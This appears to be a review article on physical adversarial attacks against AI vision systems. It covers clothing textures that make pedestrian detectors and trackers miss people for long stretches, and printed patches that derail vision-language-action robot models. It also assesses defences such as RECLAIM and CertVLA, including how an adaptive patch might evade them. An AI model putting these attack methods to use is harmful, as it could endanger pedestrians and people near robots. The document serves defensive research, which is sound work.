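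Suppose a vehicle's detector misses a pedestrian in 30 of 100 frames. If the misses are scattered, a tracker can bridge each gap using the frames on either side. If they are consecutive and the camera records 30 frames per second, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers 15 metres without detecting the pedestrian. The detector's accuracy is the same in both cases, so it does not determine whether the vehicle brakes in time.

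Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, designed a clothing texture to cause long gaps. They rendered it on a moving 3D figure and trained it on sequences of eight frames, with a loss that gives more weight to a frame if the detector has just missed the person several times in a row. Leaving out a decay factor, the weight after $k$ consecutive misses is

$$w = 1+\lambda k.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, a detection after seven misses carries 4.5 times the penalty for the attacker of a detection in the first frame. The term moderately raised the attack's success rate against one detector, from 86.35% to 89.85%.

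They then tried the texture on four trackers, using a simulated road junction filmed from a height of 4.5 metres:

| Tracker | Attack success, ordinary clothes | Attack success, AdvSerial | Longest gap, ordinary clothes | Longest gap, AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.69% | 56.72% | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8.46% | 89.46% | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| QDTrack | 14.62% | 29.23% | 13 frames | 13 frames |
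| SiamRPN++ | 4.62% | 6.15% | 6 frames | 8 frames |

DeepSORT and ByteTrack link boxes supplied by a detector, so they lose a person the detector keeps missing. SiamRPN++ needs no detector and searches each frame for a match for a stored picture of the person. The texture hardly affected SiamRPN++, but a tracker of this kind depends on its first frame, the weakness that the attack on SAM 2 exploits. QDTrack's resistance may come from its use of earlier frames, as Huang and colleagues suggest, or from differences in how it detects people.

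Huang and colleagues' most relevant test for vehicles used Sparse4D-v3, a 3D detector that combines frames over time, on a small set of driving scenes from nuScenes. The attack success rate was 36.0% with no adversarial pattern, so the rate includes ordinary misses. Two earlier patterns, T-SEA and AdvReal, both scored 36.2%, while AdvSerial scored 65.8%. They conclude that the detector filters out perturbations whose effect varies from frame to frame, but not a texture with a consistent effect.

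Another of their results weakens this explanation. An older T-shirt pattern, made without training on sequences, scored 64.6%. Combining frames stopped some patterns, but an attacker evidently does not need to train for consistency over time to get past it. The test ends with the detector's output, so it does not show whether a vehicle would have braked too late.

The physical tests used clothes printed with the texture and a surveillance camera mounted 3 or 5 metres above the ground. The detector found a person in ordinary clothes every time. When the person wore the texture, it found them in 8.73% of cases while they stood and 35.63% while they walked. Arm and leg movements hide parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's shape, so movement helped the detector even though nothing in the system measured motion. Because the camera was high, these results apply more to roadside cameras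 than to cameras on cars.

### A printed patch in front of a robot arm

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OpenVLA, an open VLA model. The attacker observes only the start of a task, then computes one fixed patch for the rest of it. The patch draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and pushes the arm towards sharp changes of direction.

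The physical test used a printed 18 cm square patch, mounted facing an overhead camera. The robot arm attempted each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, its success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. The 95% intervals for the two drops are roughly 45 to 75 and 34 to 66 percentage points, so the drops are very unlikely to be due to chance.

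The physical test did not include a harmless picture of the same size as a control, and two simulation studies of OpenVLA disagree about how much such a picture matters. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a patch of random pixels reduced success on long tasks from 54.2% to 24.2%. In *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that an adversarial patch with its pixels scrambled reduced success only from 50% to 43.3%. Some of the effect on the real arm may therefore come from placing any conspicuous object in view, although the drops in the physical test were proportionally larger than either of these.

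The patch was as still as any harmless object in the overhead camera's image, so a motion check would have had nothing to detect. In the image from a camera on the robot's wrist, the patch would shift as any stationary object should when the camera moves.

A defender could instead check the arm's path for sharp turns. In simulation, most of the attacked movements pointed 30 to 60 degrees away from the normal direction as soon as the patch appeared. But when Wang and colleagues removed the attack's term that encourages sharp turns, the average failure rate across four groups of tasks fell only from 81% to 67%. Both figures include tasks that OpenVLA would have failed without an attack. Checking the path would weaken the attack but probably not stop it. JPEG compression and blurring helped even less, leaving failure rates of 79.2% and 80.2%.

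Patches can also transfer between models. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, optimised a patch against one robot model, FastWAM, and tested it on others in simulation. It reduced FastWAM's success from 95.5% to 35.25% and that of LaWAM, whose weights they did not use, from 99% to 41.75%. Random patches reduced FastWAM's success to 62.25% and LaWAM's to 92.25%, so the presence of any patch explains much of FastWAM's drop but little of LaWAM's. The attacker chooses which object the robot will mishandle by placing the patch under it. Liu and colleagues rendered the patch with the correct perspective in both the external and the wrist camera, so comparing the two views would reveal no geometric error.

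### Damage that remains after the patch has gone

Removing a patch restores the camera's view but not the robot's position. To measure the lasting damage, Wu and colleagues saved a simulation's state at several moments during an attack, removed the patch and let the robot continue. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that plans movements in chunks of 0.4 seconds, and counted time from when the patch first measurably affected the robot's actions.

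They compared the attack with three controls. One was a patch of random pixels. The other two added errors of the same size as the attack's directly to the robot's movements, either in a new random direction for each chunk or in one fixed direction throughout. The table shows the percentage of long tasks that the robot still completed:

| Time under attack | Adversarial patch | Errors in one direction | Errors in random directions | Random patch |
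|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| 2 seconds | 36.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 95.7 |

After two seconds, the robot recovered in only 36.2% of cases, even with a clean view. The fixed-direction control shows that steady drift, as in the example of the hand, explains only a small part of this failure to recover. The adversarial errors must depend on the situation in some more harmful way, but Wu and colleagues did not find out how.

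No object left the robot's workspace, and every failed attempt ended because the robot ran out of steps. The robot might therefore recover more often if it had more steps, or if it returned to its starting position and began again, but the experiment did not test either change.

Wu and colleagues also retrained the model on states that attacks had produced, and switched to the retrained version while the patch was still visible. On long tasks, success rose from 7.7% to 47.4% if the switch came after 0.4 seconds, but only to 20.5% if it came after 2 seconds. Ordinary training on images with adversarial patches did about as well, at 48.7% and 21.8%. When the switch happened therefore mattered much more than which of the two kinds of training was used.

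### Editing the robot's view

RECLAIM, the defence by Zhu and colleagues, tries to remove the effect of a patch without retraining the model. It looks for regions that keep attracting the model's attention and discounts those where the robot's own arm should be, based on its joint angles. It then tries up to nine edits on each suspicious region, such as blurring it or filling it with surrounding colours. It chooses the edit that most reduces attention to the region and makes the model more certain of its next action. RECLAIM keeps that edit while it remains valid, and repeats the full search every 20 steps.

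In simulation, one attack reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 68.75% to 0%, and RECLAIM raised it to 52.92%. With RECLAIM, the success rate was about 54% against two other attacks and 38.33% against a fourth. The system needed to keep an edit in place, since its success rate was only 4.17% when it searched again at every step.

Zhu and colleagues generated all the patches in advance and reported no adaptive attack. Someone who knew about RECLAIM could try to make a patch that draws less attention, or place it close to the arm, where the defence discounts attention. The 52.92% figure therefore applies only to attacks not designed to evade the defence.

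RECLAIM also lowers success when there is no attack. On long tasks without a patch, success fell from 50% to 30%, a difference of only four runs out of 20. But with a plain grey square in view, it fell from 53.33% to 28.33% in 60 runs, so the drop is probably not due to chance.

With the defence, the average decision took 0.55 seconds instead of 0.27, but each full search took 5.9 seconds. Unlike a simulation, which can pause during the search, a real robot would have to stop or continue with an old edit, and the persistence results show how much damage can occur in two seconds.

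### What does CertVLA guarantee?

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, offer a guarantee that does not depend on which pattern the attacker chooses. They assume only that the patch fits inside a square of known size in each camera image. The defence uses a set of masks arranged so that, wherever such a patch is, at least one mask covers it completely:

1. Cover part of the image with one mask and compute the robot's action.
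2. Keep that mask in place, add each of the masks in turn as a second one, and recompute the action each time.
3. If all the new actions are close to the first, carry out the first action and mark it as certified.
4. Otherwise, start again with a different first mask. If none passes, carry out the best candidate without a certificate.

One of the second masks must hide the patch, so the action computed with it cannot depend on the patch. A certified action is therefore close to one that the model would have chosen without seeing the patch at all. If $A_i$ is the action with mask $i$ and $A_{ij}$ the action with masks $i$ and $j$, "close" means

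$$d(A_{ij},\,A_i)\;\le\;\tau\,Q_{ij}\quad\text{for every } j,$$

where $d$ is the average difference between two actions, as a share of each control's range. $Q_{ij}$ is a high but normal value of this difference for that pair of masks, measured without an attack, and $\tau$ is a tolerance shared by all pairs.

A run counts as certified only if every decision in it passes. Even then, the guarantee covers the robot's actions, not the success of its task. If the masks hide the cup, for example, the model could consistently choose the same useless action. Because $d$ is an average across controls, it can also be small when one control has a large error. For a robot arm with seven controls, the average difference is 7% if the gripper is off by 49% of its range and the other six controls are exactly right.

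The assumption about patch size is harder to satisfy on a moving robot. A patch grows in the wrist camera's image as the hand approaches it and may become larger than the masks allow. The defence cannot detect this from the image, so it might still mark an action as certified when the guarantee no longer applies.

Lu and colleagues set the tolerance so that at least half of ordinary runs should pass. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but guarantee less about each one. In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of tasks under patch attacks, all with a certificate. Another model, $\pi_0$, completed 83.5% of tasks, but only 61.75% of all tasks were both completed and certified.

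On a real robot arm, an adversarial patch reduced the success rate from 90% to 40%. CertVLA raised it to 60%, with certificates for 30%. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the improvement is two extra successes and could easily be due to chance.

The masks also require a lot of computation. With 64 masks, one of the settings tested, a certified decision needs at least 66 runs of the model, and a decision that fails could need more than 4,000. Zhu and colleagues measured 0.27 seconds for one OpenVLA decision, so 66 runs in sequence would take over 17 seconds. Processing many masked images at once or using a faster model would reduce the delay.

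### How far does a vehicle travel before the alarm?

A motion check that needs three frames takes 0.1 seconds at 30 frames per second, and a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time. A 40-frame window takes about 1.3 seconds, in which the vehicle covers 20 metres. Computing time adds to these delays.

The vehicle then has to brake. If it slows by 6 metres per second every second, it needs another 18.75 metres to stop. Waiting for the longer window therefore nearly doubles the total distance. The longer window may be more reliable, however, and a compromise is to brake gently after three frames and hard only if the 40-frame check agrees. With gentle braking at 2 metres per second every second, the distances are:

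| Response | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|
| Brake hard after 3 frames | 20.3 m |
| Brake gently after 3 frames, then hard after 40 | 31.6 m |
| Wait for 40 frames, then brake hard | 38.8 m |

The two-stage response saves about 7 metres compared with waiting, and a false alarm from the short check causes only a brief loss of speed. These are calculations that assume a dry road and instant braking, not results from a vehicle.

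For a robot arm with a camera recording 20 frames per second, a 40-frame window takes 2 seconds. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a robot that had been under attack for that long completed only 36.2% of long tasks. The researchers measured this time from when the patch first affected the robot's actions, which on long tasks was typically at step 58, or nearly 3 seconds into the run. A check that recognised the patch by its appearance could use those first seconds to detect it before it affected the robot's actions. On a second group of tasks, the patch typically had an effect at the first moment measured, so a check would not have this extra time.

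### Choosing a response to an alarm

The robot studies tested three responses: removing the patch, editing or masking the image, and switching to a retrained model. None tested slowing down, stopping, moving the camera, consulting another sensor or asking a person, so the argument for these responses is based on reasoning about how the systems work.

| Response | Possible benefit | Main risk | Evidence |
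|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or mask the image | The robot can continue its task | The edit may hide something the robot needs | Simulation and a few real trials |
| Switch to a retrained model | No need to find the patch | Much less effective after 2 seconds | Simulation |
| Slow down | Shorter braking distance and more frames per metre | The patch stays in view | Proposed |
| Stop | Errors no longer accumulate | Stopping may be dangerous, or be what the attacker wants | Proposed |
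| Move the camera | The pattern may not work from another angle | The misled model may choose the movement | Proposed |
| Consult another sensor | A printed pattern may not affect it | It may not measure the fact in doubt | Tested for detection only |
| Ask a person | A person can recognise an unfamiliar trick | Slow, and false alarms use up attention | Proposed |

False alarms limit how drastic the response can be. The example detector that wrongly flagged 1% of frames raised about 20 false alarms per hour, so a vehicle that stopped for each one would stop about every three minutes. An attacker could also block a road just by triggering the detector. Stopping is usually safer for a robot arm, unless it is holding something hot or heavy over a person.

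Some indirect evidence supports moving the camera. In physical tests by Huang and colleagues, textures made for two of the detectors lost nearly all their effect from a few directions behind the person. But Liu and colleagues optimised their patch for two cameras at once, so a second view may be just as misleading. A fixed routine, rather than the VLA model, should choose the robot's new viewpoint, because the patch may already be influencing the model.

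Another sensor is useful if it measures what the camera may have got wrong. Radar can detect a pedestrian regardless of what is printed on their shirt, and a force sensor in a gripper can detect whether the robot has picked anything up, but neither can read a traffic sign. Man and colleagues found that adding vehicle speeds made mislabelled objects much easier to detect, but they did not test what the vehicle should do next.

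A person needs time to understand the scene, so a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second would have to slow down or stop before requesting a person's input. A robot arm can usually wait, and the person could remove the patch and return the arm to its starting position before the task resumes.
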